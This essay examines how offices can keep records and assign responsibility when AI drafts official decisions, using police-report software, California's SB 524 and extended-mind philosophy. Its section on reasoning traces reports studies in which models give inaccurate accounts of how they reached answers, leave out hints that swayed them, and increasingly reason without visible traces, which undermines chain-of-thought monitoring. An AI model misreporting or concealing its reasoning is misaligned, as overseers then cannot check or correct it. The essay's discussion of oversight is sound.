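An office can question its officers on the day they sign and save their answers, but those answers cover only the officers' part of the decision. To learn how the AI arrived at its draft, a reviewer needs records of its inputs and outputs.

### The parts of a decision record

For the benefits officer's refusal letter, a full record would have eight parts.

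| Record | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, such as the two statements | Whether the draft got the facts right |
| Prompt, including instructions the vendor added | What task the software had, and whether the wording favoured refusal |
| Model version and settings | Which system to test, and whether a known fault affected the case |
| Documents the software retrieved | Whether it used the current rule or an old one |
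| Results from other tools, such as a database search | Whether a mistake came from the model or the database |
| The AI's draft | Which words the software wrote |
| The officer's edits | What she noticed and corrected |
| The officer's own reasons | Why she accepted the rest |

The parts of the record are more useful together than separately. A legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 524* (2025), recounts a health worker's testimony about an AI system that described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient had mentioned pine needles in the yard. Anyone with the recording and the draft could find the source of that mistake in minutes. With the draft alone, a reader would know that the software wrote the phrase but not whether the patient had said something to justify it. With only the final notes, the reader also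 couldn't tell whether the software or the doctor wrote it.

An office can sometimes fill a gap from other records. If it kept both the draft and the final letter, it can compare them to find the officer's changes. Her reasons are harder to recover, because she would leave the draft unchanged whether she checked it thoroughly and found nothing wrong or didn't check it at all.

### Running the request again

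If an office has lost the draft, running the software again on the same file may not reproduce it. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, choosing each according to how probable the candidates are. Most products make this choice partly at random, so a second run can differ within a few words, and all the later text depends on those words.

Turning off a model's randomness does not always make its answers repeatable. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab describe giving a model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and having it always choose the most probable next piece of text. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

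The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With three significant figures, for example:

(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00

1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01

A server usually processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the model's numbers are added, which slightly changes the rounded result. When two continuations are almost equally probable, that small difference can decide which one the model produces. Horace He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests had no effect, and got the same answer all 1,000 times. A company running a model can therefore make its answers exactly repeatable, but it has to set this up and accept some loss of speed.

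Reproducing the AI's output is harder a year later, because the vendor may have replaced the model or changed its instructions, and the database may contain new rules. The judge in *Matter of Weber* got three different sums from three computers even though the product was still close to its earlier form when he ran his queries.

Repeated runs are useful if the office still has the same model, prompt and file. If it runs the request 100 times and 97 drafts recommend refusal, the lost draft was probably typical. If only 55 do, the recommendation was close to a coin toss, and the officer should have known that before signing.

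### Asking the model for its reasons

The office could also ask the software why it recommended refusal. A year later, the software would generate a new explanation rather than recalling its original reasoning, but its explanation can be inaccurate even if the office asks moments after the recommendation.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's explanation of its reasoning with the activity inside it. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time, add 36 and 59. Some pathways inside the model estimated the sum while others worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

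A user would have had no reason to doubt this explanation, since the school method is correct and gives 95. The model had learned from human writing how people explain sums, much as the shoppers who chose stockings knew what people usually say about stockings. The example shows that a sensible explanation and a correct answer are not enough to establish how the model reached the answer, although one sum in one small model cannot show how often such explanations are wrong.

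### Axon's Draft One

The best-documented case of a missing draft comes from American policing. Axon, the country's largest supplier of police body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One that drafts reports from the cameras' audio but does not analyse the video. The officer corrects the draft, fills in bracketed gaps, types their name under a statement and copies the text into the police report.

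The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, investigated Axon's Draft One in July 2025 using police records and the company's manuals. It found that the AI's draft disappeared when the officer closed the window, and that the tool kept no later versions. The logs showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but no record showed which sentences the officer had written. A supervisor therefore could not tell whether officers were correcting the drafts or passing them on unchanged.

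Some police departments could not find the reports written with Draft One. The department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the disclosure's wording. Axon, the tool's maker, tracked which reports used it and exported the list for a Colorado department that was struggling to answer a journalist's request.

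An Axon product manager had said publicly that the company discarded the drafts "by design", because it did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that nobody expects officers to save every version of a report they type in a word processor. The comparison has some force, but a Draft One draft, unlike one typed by the officer who witnessed the events, comes from software that was not at the scene, so a court has an obvious interest in knowing what the software contributed.

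Axon wrote in a reply to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that its safeguards make the use of AI "visible at every stage". They do show that an officer used AI, but EFF's complaint was about what the AI had written. The drafts evidently also had some value to the company, since Axon (2025) describes a process that compares the AI's draft with the submitted report and stores the results.

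Axon's *Draft One User Guide* describes optional settings meant to make officers read their drafts. One inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which the officer must delete before submitting the report. Another requires changes to between 10 and 40 per cent of the words, although moving words around counts as a change. An officer could satisfy both settings and still miss a wrong date. Officers can also copy up to half of a draft in short pieces before the tool requires them to sign anything.

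Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes a police sergeant in Heber City, Utah, where an AI-written report stated that an officer had turned into a frog. The microphone had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Any reader would catch that error, but dialogue from a crime drama might produce a sentence that looked normal in a police report.

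### California's SB 524

California's legislature responded with SB 524, which came into force on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 524* requires police agencies to state in any report written wholly or partly with AI that they used it, and to name the program. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct. The first AI draft does not count as the officer's statement, but agencies must keep it for as long as they keep the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings it drew on.

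By signing, officers verify that the facts are true, and they may have to go back to the footage to do so. In Draft One's standard wording, they instead state that they believe the report matches their "recollection", which the draft may already have influenced.

The bill's sponsor, the California Public Defenders Association, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that agencies could meet all the bill's requirements by adjusting Draft One's settings. EFF, another supporter of the bill, pointed out that this was not true of the requirement to keep drafts. Axon then scheduled a retention feature for December 2025 to help agencies comply with new laws that require them to keep the drafts. The feature is off until an agency turns it on.

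| Record | Draft One, according to Axon's guide | SB 524 |
|---|---|---|
| Officer who used the tool | Logged | Required |
| Recordings behind the draft | Logged | Required |
| Officer's typed or spoken notes to the tool | Not stored | Not required |
| First AI draft | Stored if the agency chooses | Required |
| Versions between the first draft and the report | Not stored | Not required |
| Officer's signature | Logged with the statement's full wording | Required |
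| Officer's reasons for accepting or changing the draft | Not stored | Not required |

The third row matters because officers can add details by typing or speaking before Draft One writes anything. Axon encourages them to treat these details as "an informal memo for your eyes only". Suppose a draft states that a driver smelled of alcohol, but nobody mentions a smell on the recording. If the log shows that the officer gave the tool no notes, the model probably made up the smell. If the officer did give it notes, the smell may have come from either the notes or the model, and nobody can check which. The law defines the first draft as text produced "solely" by AI, but such a draft can already contain the officer's own evidence.

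An earlier version of the bill would also have required a record of who changed each report. The enacted version does not, but the signed report usually shows who made the changes, unless a supervisor edited it too.

The Peace Officers Research Association of California opposed the bill. It objected to the cost of storing drafts and warned that a disclosure on every page would make courts and defence lawyers distrust reports, even when an officer had used AI only to correct grammar.

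Other authorities have asked for less or refused the reports altogether. In its review of 2025, EFF describes a Utah law that requires a disclosure and a statement that the officer checked the report, but mentions no requirement to keep the draft. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, decided not to accept police narratives produced with AI.

### An Arizona court cannot tell who wrote the report

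An Arizona case soon seemed to support the association's warning about distrust. On 29 October 2026, a state trooper arrested a man he accused of driving drunk at about 100 miles per hour. The trooper's report ended with a notice that he had written it with help from Truleo, a competitor of Draft One, and that it reflected his own observations and recollections. At the first hearing, Daniel Fenzel of the Maricopa County Superior Court released the man. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), Fenzel said he could not tell whether AI had written all or part of the allegations, and so could not determine whether there was probable cause for the arrest.

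The case continued after the order, and the man missed his court date on 12 November (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*). Later that month, the county's prosecutors emailed police agencies about AI disclosures in police reports (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*).

The police department's policy required the trooper to check the draft against the camera footage and a supervisor to review the report. If both did so, the report may have been accurate in every detail, but Fenzel could not tell from the notice. A saved draft would have shown him who wrote which words. It would not have shown whether the man smelled of alcohol, but the trooper could have testified about that, whoever had typed the sentence.

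The decision also gives officers a reason not to disclose that they used the tool, since a trooper who used it and left out the notice might have had no trouble. Courts that want honest disclosures will need to give officers a way to show what they checked. Otherwise, the most careful departments will lose cases that they would have won if they had been less open.

### What a reasoning trace is evidence of

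The records in the Draft One case don't show how the model got from the audio to the draft. Many newer systems write a reasoning trace before they answer, and an office could save it. A trace is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because the model produces its answer from text that already includes the trace. If the trace contains the wrong date for a resignation and the recommendation depends on that date, the trace probably shows where the error came from.

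A trace is faithful if the reasons in it influenced the answer, and complete if it leaves out nothing important. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether traces mention a known influence. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so a complete trace would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length did not indicate completeness.

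Both models are old, and the percentages may not apply to current ones, but this kind of omission is still a concern for an office that relies on traces. An employer might add to his statement that the man was "always trouble". The model could give this remark some weight and then write a trace that covers only the rule on resignations, and a tribunal reading it would find nothing wrong.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing it down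 closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. If this continues, each new model may leave less of its reasoning in the traces that offices save, even if nobody intends it.

When a model has to write out its steps to solve a problem, a step missing from the trace is probably a step it did not take. But a model that can solve the problem without writing may have taken the step anyway, so a trace that never mentions the employer's remark is poor evidence that the remark had no effect. A mistake that appears in the trace is still worth investigating. The institute concludes that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

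An office can test whether the employer's remark influences the AI's recommendations without relying on the trace. It could run the original request 100 times with the remark and 100 times without it. If 90 drafts recommend refusal in the first set and 60 in the second, the remark makes refusal more likely. The test cannot establish that the remark changed the recommendation in the man's own case, since many drafts recommend refusal even without the remark. It also requires the original inputs, prompt and model version, so these records are at least as valuable as the trace.

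If the officer sees only a summary of the trace, an office that saves the full trace should also save the summary. Otherwise, a tribunal may blame her for missing a warning she was never shown.

### An approval log and a record of reasons

Even a complete and faithful trace would explain only why the software recommended refusal. Most systems record the signer's part by logging the approval. Draft One's log entry gives the officer's name, the recordings and the wording of the statement they signed. This helps if an officer later denies signing or someone needs to know who authorised the report. But an agency normally uses the same wording every time, so the entry for a report the officer checked line by line would look like the entry for one they never read.

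A record of the reasons for a decision would contain details specific to the case. The benefits officer might write: "He says he complained about the unpaid shifts. The only message in the file is dated after he resigned. I corrected the resignation date." A tribunal could check each sentence against the file, and the man could respond, perhaps by producing an earlier message.

A compulsory box for reasons will not produce such notes by itself. Busy officers may paste in a stock sentence, such as "evidence reviewed and rule correctly applied", which gives a tribunal no more information than the log. An office can look for sentences that recur across many files. It is harder to deal with officers who also ask the software to write the note, because the note may be specific and accurate without reflecting anything the officer thought. If officers dictate their reasons for the software to tidy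 up, the office should keep the dictation.

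## Whether an AI assistant can be part of the signer's mind

If an AI assistant stores the benefits officer's reasons, she might tell the tribunal that she never forgot them, because she keeps them in her software the way other people keep theirs in their heads. Some philosophers would take this literally because, according to the theory of extended cognition, things outside the body can be parts of a person's thinking. Looking up a reason could then count as remembering it. But this would also make the assistant part of the officer, whose job is to check it.

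### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument for this view is in *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). It begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in the imagination takes about a second, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, and Clark and Chalmers conclude that the turning on the screen is part of the players' thinking. Their general rule, the parity principle, is that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it thinking when it happened inside the head.

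They then apply this idea to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and walks there. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he opened his notebook.

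A critic might object that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address. Clark and Chalmers reply that nobody describes Inga as believing that her memory contains the address. Otto uses his notebook just as routinely, so adding a belief about the notebook would complicate every explanation of his behaviour without improving it.

A notebook must meet certain conditions to qualify. Otto rarely acts without consulting his when it is relevant, can easily find information in it, and automatically accepts what it says. Each entry is also there because he consciously endorsed it at some point. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this last condition is necessary, because people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. Clark's *Memento's Revenge* restates only the other three.

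### The officer's argument

The officer can make a good case from this theory. When someone asks Otto where the museum is, he looks in his notebook and answers, and on this theory he knew all along. Similarly, when the tribunal asks the officer why she refused the claim, she opens her assistant and answers that the man resigned without first complaining about his unpaid shifts. She can argue that she doesn't need to keep her reasons in her head if Otto doesn't need to keep the address in his. An occasional software failure would not matter either, since Inga keeps her beliefs while she is asleep. Clark and Chalmers even allow that a secretary or accountant could hold some of a person's beliefs, if the person trusts and relies on them enough and can easily reach them.

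She could go further and apply the parity principle to the reasoning that produced the draft. If her brain had compared the two statements without her noticing, and the answer had come to her as a hunch, we would call the comparison her own thinking. She could argue that the assistant's comparison is hers too, even if she read only the letter.

But this would not help the officer much at the tribunal. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's survey could not report what made them prefer the stockings on the right, although it happened in their own heads. Even if the tribunal agreed that the assistant's comparison was part of her own thinking, it would still have to find out what that comparison was.

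### Testing the assistant

Whether the assistant meets the conditions depends partly on what it has stored. This may be a note the officer wrote of her reasons, or a draft she skimmed and approved.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | Officer's own note | Reasons in a draft she skimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted whenever relevant | Yes | Only if she keeps returning to it | Only if she keeps returning to it |
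| Easy to reach | Yes | Yes, while the office keeps the software and the file | Yes, while the office keeps the software and the file |
| Accepted automatically | Yes | Probably | Yes, if she trusts the software |
| Consciously endorsed in the past | Yes | Yes | No, though she approved the letter |

The condition of regular use is hard to meet. Clark and Chalmers would be much less willing to credit Otto with a lasting belief if he had looked up the address only once, in a guidebook. An officer who opens a year-old file only because a tribunal has called her is in much the same position. The rules and procedures she looks up every day are better candidates for being part of her mind.

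On this argument, the software's mistakes are also the officer's own. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto with an identical brain, whose notebook wrongly puts the museum on 51st Street. They say the twin believes the museum is there, and he walks to that address. Similarly, if the assistant has stored the wrong resignation date and the officer relies on it as Otto relies on his notebook, she has a false belief about the man's case. If she claims the assistant's good reasons as part of her mind, she cannot blame the software for the wrong date.

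Dropping the condition of past endorsement would help the officer who skimmed the draft, because reasons she had never read might then count as hers. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether someone believes the contents of a page before reading it. Whatever the answer, a tribunal has good reason to keep the condition, because it wants to know her reasons when she made the decision. She can adopt the draft's reasons when she reads them a year later, but she would then be giving the tribunal a new justification.

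The way she uses the assistant may matter too. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes "Digital Andy", a language model that answers questions about Clark's philosophy using a database of 58 of his publications. When someone asks a question, a separate app searches the database and passes the relevant extracts to the model. Smart and colleagues doubt that the database is part of an extended system belonging to the model, because Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas the model just receives what the app sends it. They add that one could equally regard the model as part of the app's extended system. The three disagree about how much this matters, and the argument is Smart's view.

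Case-management software in a benefits office could similarly receive an appeal, get a draft from the model, show it to a referee, record the signature and send the letter. By Smart's reasoning, it is at least as natural to call the referee part of the software's process as to call the software part of the referee's mind. An officer who asks the assistant her own questions is more like Otto.

### Accepting and checking

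The automatic acceptance condition causes the most trouble for oversight. In Clark's later version, information from the notebook "should not usually be subject to critical scrutiny", and Otto should trust it about as much as he trusts a clear memory. Clark used this condition to rule out Google searches on a phone, and he thought other people would rarely qualify either.

An officer who reviews a draft is supposed to examine it critically, and if she does, the assistant fails Clark's condition and is not part of her mind. The assistant comes closer to meeting the condition when she accepts whatever it produces, so automation bias would strengthen her claim that it is part of her mind, even though she has stopped checking its work.

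An office that requires a signature on every draft usually wants an independent second opinion. If the assistant is part of the officer's mind, she is reviewing her own work, and the office gets only one opinion. People can find mistakes in their own work, but someone else may notice mistakes they keep missing.

Clark (2015), in *What 'Extended Me' Knows*, describes a closely related dilemma about knowledge. Many philosophers think that a person knows something only if their being right is partly due to their own ability. If Otto carefully monitors the reliability of his notebook, his ability contributes to his being right, but the notebook starts to look like equipment rather than part of his mind. If he never thinks about its reliability, the notebook works more like ordinary memory, but his being right is harder to credit to his ability.

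### Whose success is it?

Clark takes the demand for ability from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, who imagines a man called Temp reading the temperature from a broken thermometer. A hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to match the reading, so Temp is always right. Pritchard says Temp still does not know the temperature, because his success has nothing to do with his own skill. Clark compares Temp to a darts player whose darts steer themselves to the bull's-eye. Pritchard holds that a reliable method gives someone knowledge only if it is integrated with the rest of their thinking, so that they deserve a significant share of the credit for being right.

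Suppose a referee receives 100 drafts from the software, of which 90 are correct. If she signs them all, 90 of her rulings will be correct, but only because the drafts already were. If she corrects six of the ten bad drafts without spoiling any good ones, 96 will be correct, and the extra six are due to her. Her overall record would look reliable in both cases, so an office that wants to know what she contributes has to look at how she handles the bad drafts.

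Orestis Palermos's standard requires less conscious effort. In Clark's account of it, a person can trust a source without being able to say why, if the source is well enough connected to the rest of their thinking that they notice and respond when something goes wrong. A referee could meet this standard by reliably stopping drafts that cite the wrong law, yet be unable to explain to a tribunal why she accepted the other parts of a draft. The standard is therefore a reasonable test of whether she can catch errors, but not of whether she can answer for her decisions.

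Clark argues that people can even notice unconsciously that a source is unreliable. According to the theory he favours, the brain constantly estimates how reliable its sources of information are and weights them accordingly. In his version of the thermometer story, the helper takes Wednesdays off, and the brain of a second character, Temp2, gradually learns that the thermometer is unreliable on those days. She stops paying attention to it on Wednesdays without realising that she distrusts it. Otto's brain could monitor his notebook in the same way, so the notebook could be part of his mind and still give him knowledge.

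This may solve the problem for Otto, but it helps the officer less. Temp2's brain needs some sign that the Wednesday readings are wrong, whereas an officer may never hear that a refusal was wrong. Temp2 also could not explain why she had ignored the thermometer. An officer who unconsciously distrusted certain drafts in the same way might stop some bad ones, but she would have no reasons to give the tribunal.

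Clark also allows for conscious checking. If a calculator gives an answer far from someone's rough estimate, they can check whether they mistyped a number. He thinks such scrutiny counts only temporarily against the tool being part of the mind. The officer could therefore use the assistant fluently while she gathers the facts, and treat it as an outside source when she reviews the draft. This is probably the most practical answer to the dilemma, but it requires her to become sceptical at the right moment, and when participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they followed it most of the time.

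Smart, Andrada and Clowes argue in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind* that a tool does not have to go unnoticed to be part of the mind. In *Phenomenal transparency, Cognitive extension, and Predictive processing*, Facchin points out that Clark's own theory of the brain suggests that people pay attention to such tools when they use them. If they are right, the officer's assistant could be part of her mind even when she looks at it closely.

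However, a person can notice a tool without doubting it. Otto could be fully aware of his notebook and still believe every word in it. Automatic acceptance is what conflicts with oversight, so the conflict remains even if tools can be noticeable. One could also relax the requirement of automatic acceptance, since people sometimes doubt memories that are still their own. The officer could then check a part of her own mind, but whether she would find its mistakes is a question for experiments like those on reviewers. Calling the assistant part of her mind does not help to answer it.

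### Critics of the extended mind

Many philosophers deny that Otto's notebook is part of his mind. Two of them, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, argue that writing has meaning only because people have agreed on what the marks mean, whereas the brain's own states do not depend on such conventions. Clark replies that someone who solves a problem by imagining overlapping circles is plainly thinking, even though the meaning of the circles is also conventional. Adams and Aizawa admit that it is unclear how much of each thought process must have meaning that does not depend on convention.

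They also argue that human memory follows patterns that notebooks, photo albums and electronic organisers do not share. For example, people tend to remember the first and last items on a list best. Critics have made the same point with the generation effect, which is people's tendency to remember sentences they produced themselves better than sentences they copied. A notebook preserves both equally well. Clark replies that nobody can tell without empirical research whether one science could cover both kinds of memory, and that processes inside the brain may differ from one another just as much.

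Clark has a point about the future of science, but the differences between saved text and an officer's memory already matter to a tribunal. Memory fades and saved text does not, but someone else can delete or overwrite the text. A tribunal should therefore ask the office who wrote the saved note and whether anyone has changed it since.

*Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition*, a reply to Clark, accepts that thinking could in principle extend beyond the head, but treats this as a familiar idea and places the real dispute over a more radical claim. An officer who shows that an assistant could be part of someone's mind has therefore not shown that hers is. Clark distinguishes his theory from the more modest claim that people's thinking depends heavily on outside support. The modest claim explains what happens in a benefits office just as well. If the tribunal accepts only that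 claim, the officer can no longer say that she never forgot her reasons, but her note is just as good as evidence of what they were.

### When the assistant does the reasoning

Otto's notebook only stores what he writes in it. He decides for himself that he wants to see the exhibition, and uses the notebook to look up where it is. *The extended hollowed mind* argues that comparing language models with calculators or search engines is misleading, because language models can also do the reasoning that combines different pieces of information. A drafting tool can compare the statements, apply the rule and recommend refusal before the officer has started to think about the case.

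Psychologists often call quick, intuitive thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chiriatti and colleagues describe AI as a "System 0" that processes information in advance and can improve both. Xu and colleagues warn that the AI products people use often do the opposite, by presenting a fluent conclusion that users accept intuitively before they begin to deliberate.

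Their data cannot establish this. They used software to classify 1,223 research papers on how people interact with AI and found that about two-thirds of those from early 2026 favoured making AI effortless to use. This indicates what researchers are trying to build, not how users think. Still, the idea of a System 0 identifies a real difference from Otto, who chose what to put in his notebook. If the assistant's summary leaves out the man's complaint to his manager, the officer cannot weigh it, however carefully she thinks about the rest.

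The assistant can also change what she believes. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) uses the term "belief offloading" for relying on outside help to form, keep or revise a belief. It gives three conditions for this to happen with AI. The person must adopt the belief because of the AI's output, reason or act on it, and continue to do so over time. In the paper's example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy food, goes to the expensive supermarket it suggests, and keeps shopping there. The paper defines belief offloading as requiring all three conditions, but later says that the first two may be enough.

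Suppose the assistant's drafts repeatedly treat unpaid shifts as too weak a reason for resigning. After a few months, the officer may believe that this is the rule and apply it even when the software is switched off. Unlike Otto's belief, which stays in his notebook, this one is in the officer's own memory, and she may not know where it came from. She will then judge new drafts by a standard she learned from old ones. She could read every word of them and disagree with any that departed from that standard, yet never notice that the standard was wrong.

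Guingrich and colleagues give a conceptual account and did not run an experiment, so it is unclear how often this happens to professionals. It is plausible, though, because participants in Zindulka's experiment often remembered the chatbot's ideas as their own. An office could check for it by asking officers to decide some cases without a draft and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who had never used the software.

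Guingrich and colleagues also point out that a belief is more than stored information, since the person who holds it is answerable for it. Otto can answer for the address by explaining that he wrote it down when he heard it. The officer would find it harder to answer for a rule she had absorbed from hundreds of drafts.

### Relying on an expert

The officer may not need to claim that the assistant is part of her mind. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that it can be rational to rely on an expert whose conclusions one cannot check. Patients do this when they accept a diagnosis, and nobody thinks the doctor is part of the patient's mind.

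Clark discusses a more everyday example from Pritchard. Jenny gets off a train in an unfamiliar town and asks the first person she meets for directions. If that person is reliable, she can come to know the way, even though most of the credit belongs to someone else. But she must have some judgement of her own, so that she would not have asked an obvious tourist or believed a plainly false answer.

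An officer could defend a refusal in a similar way. She could tell the tribunal that she did not weigh the evidence herself, that the software had been right in 95 per cent of similar cases, and that she saw no sign that this case was an exception. This might be a good reason to believe the refusal was correct. If it is also how she made the decision, she has reconstructed her reasoning, and more honestly than if she had worked out an argument for the hearing.

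The man would learn very little about his own case from it, however, and it would show that her signature had added almost nothing to the software's recommendation. Its value also depends on where the 95 per cent figure came from. If reviewers decided the test cases themselves before seeing the drafts, the figure gives her a reason to trust the software. But if the office only counted how many drafts its officers had approved, she would be trusting the software because her colleagues did.

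## What responsibility requires of the person who signs

An officer who admits that she relied on the software's record has told the tribunal how she made her decision. If the refusal was wrong, the tribunal may also want to know whether she is to blame. That depends on what she knew and controlled when she signed, and on what others had decided before the letter reached her.

### Accountability and answerability

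Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, or the forum may block or change the decision. Bovens argues that without possible consequences, the actor is only supplying information.

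By this definition, an officer whom a tribunal can question and overrule is accountable even if she remembers nothing. But the tribunal learns very little from her, because she can describe nothing she did beyond signing.

Philosophers use some of the same words differently. *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Shoemaker, 2011) distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. An act is attributable to someone if it reflects on their character. They are answerable for it if others can assess the reasons they took to justify it. They are accountable, in a narrower sense than Bovens's, if others may blame or punish them for failing to meet the demands of a relationship. An officer who refuses a claim after skimming the file may show that she is careless, have poor grounds for the refusal, and wrong the claimant, whom she owed a proper review.

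Shoemaker also thinks that demanding a justification makes sense only if the person can give one. His examples are emotions that persist against someone's better judgement, such as a mother's love for a son who has become a serial killer. The same reasoning would make it pointless to question an officer who has forgotten the case. Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, replies that a question can be appropriate even when the honest answer is that there is no answer. Smith (2012), replying to Shoemaker in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that a person need not even remember her reasons, as long as she had some and others can reasonably expect her to defend them.

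Smith's argument explains why a tribunal may fairly question the forgetful officer, but not how it could learn anything from her. If oversight is supposed to provide someone who can answer for a decision, that person must be both obliged and able to explain it.

*Answerability without reasons* argues that people fundamentally answer to practical standards, not for their reasons. A tribunal could also ask whether the officer compared the two statements and checked the rule, as her job required. A good log might show whether she did, even if she remembers nothing.

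### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they had enough control over it and were sufficiently aware of what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the awareness condition with John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems blameless, unless he is to blame for his mistake. Philosophers disagree about exactly what a person must be aware of, but the candidates are the action itself, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives.

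Both conditions apply at the time a person acts. An officer who checked the file and corrected a date was responsible for that work when she signed, and she remains responsible for it even if she later forgets it. If she lacked some knowledge when she signed, a good explanation a year later does not change that.

An officer may lack control even if the software has an approve button and a reject button. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth et al., 2026) tested how the number of options affects people's sense of responsibility. In the study, 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system offered each person one, two, four or all six of the possible actions, and everyone could also reject all the actions they were offered. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People who were offered only one action felt less responsible for the crash than the others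 did, but there was no significant difference between those offered two, four or six.

The single-action screen resembles a sign-off, in which the signer can approve or refuse the draft. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. Participants given only one action made the best decisions in the first nine emergencies, because the AI always left them the right one. By this measure, the people who contributed most to safety therefore exercised the least judgement, and Faas and colleagues question whether an organisation should require a person in such an arrangement.

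The study measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. A designer could exploit the difference by adding a useless second option to make signers feel responsible. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Ignorance excuses people less, or not at all, if they are to blame for being ignorant. Suppose John had thrown away the fitness centre's instruction booklet without reading it. Many philosophers would trace his blame for Mary's injury back to that choice. Holly Smith calls a choice that leaves someone ignorant in this way a "benighting act". An officer who signs without opening the file may similarly be to blame for a refusal she did not know was wrong.

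Tracing can also apply to her memory. Nelkin and Rickless, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argue that people can be responsible for what they do after forgetting something if they knew they might forget it. An officer who checks a file carefully but writes no note, though she has time and knows she will forget the file, may therefore be to blame for having no answer at the tribunal, which is a different failing from refusing the wrong claim.

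The difficulty with tracing is knowing where to stop. If the officer skimmed the file because she believed the software was reliable, she may not have known that skimming was wrong either. Zimmerman and Rosen argue that her blame must then rest on an earlier choice, and so on back to something she did while knowing it was wrong. Few careless acts have such a history, so most people who do wrong in ignorance would be blameless. This would excuse nearly everyone with automation bias, since people who trust a machine too much seldom realise it.

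Other philosophers find this result hard to accept. FitzPatrick holds that people are to blame for their ignorance if they could reasonably have avoided it, given their abilities and opportunities, and failed to do so through vices such as laziness or overconfidence. Levy objects that someone who does not recognise these vices has no reason, from their own point of view, to correct them. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, also rejects the strict version of tracing, because he thinks it defines control too narrowly. FitzPatrick's test seems the most useful for an office, because applying it means examining what training, warnings and time the officer had.

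When a signer has too little time to check a decision, responsibility can often be traced to someone else. Suppose that reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, but an office expects an officer to sign 90 rulings in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which leaves her five minutes for each. She could not reasonably have been expected to notice every wrong date, so most of the blame for a wrong refusal belongs to the manager who set the target, particularly if he knew how long a file takes.

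The officer may still be to blame for signing a form that says she reviewed the file when she knows she read only the letter. She could tell her manager or write on the form what she did read. How much blame she deserves for staying silent depends partly on how much speaking up would have harmed her. But signing a false statement does not give her the knowledge or time she needed to prevent the error, so it cannot make her responsible for everything in the letter.

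### The responsibility gap

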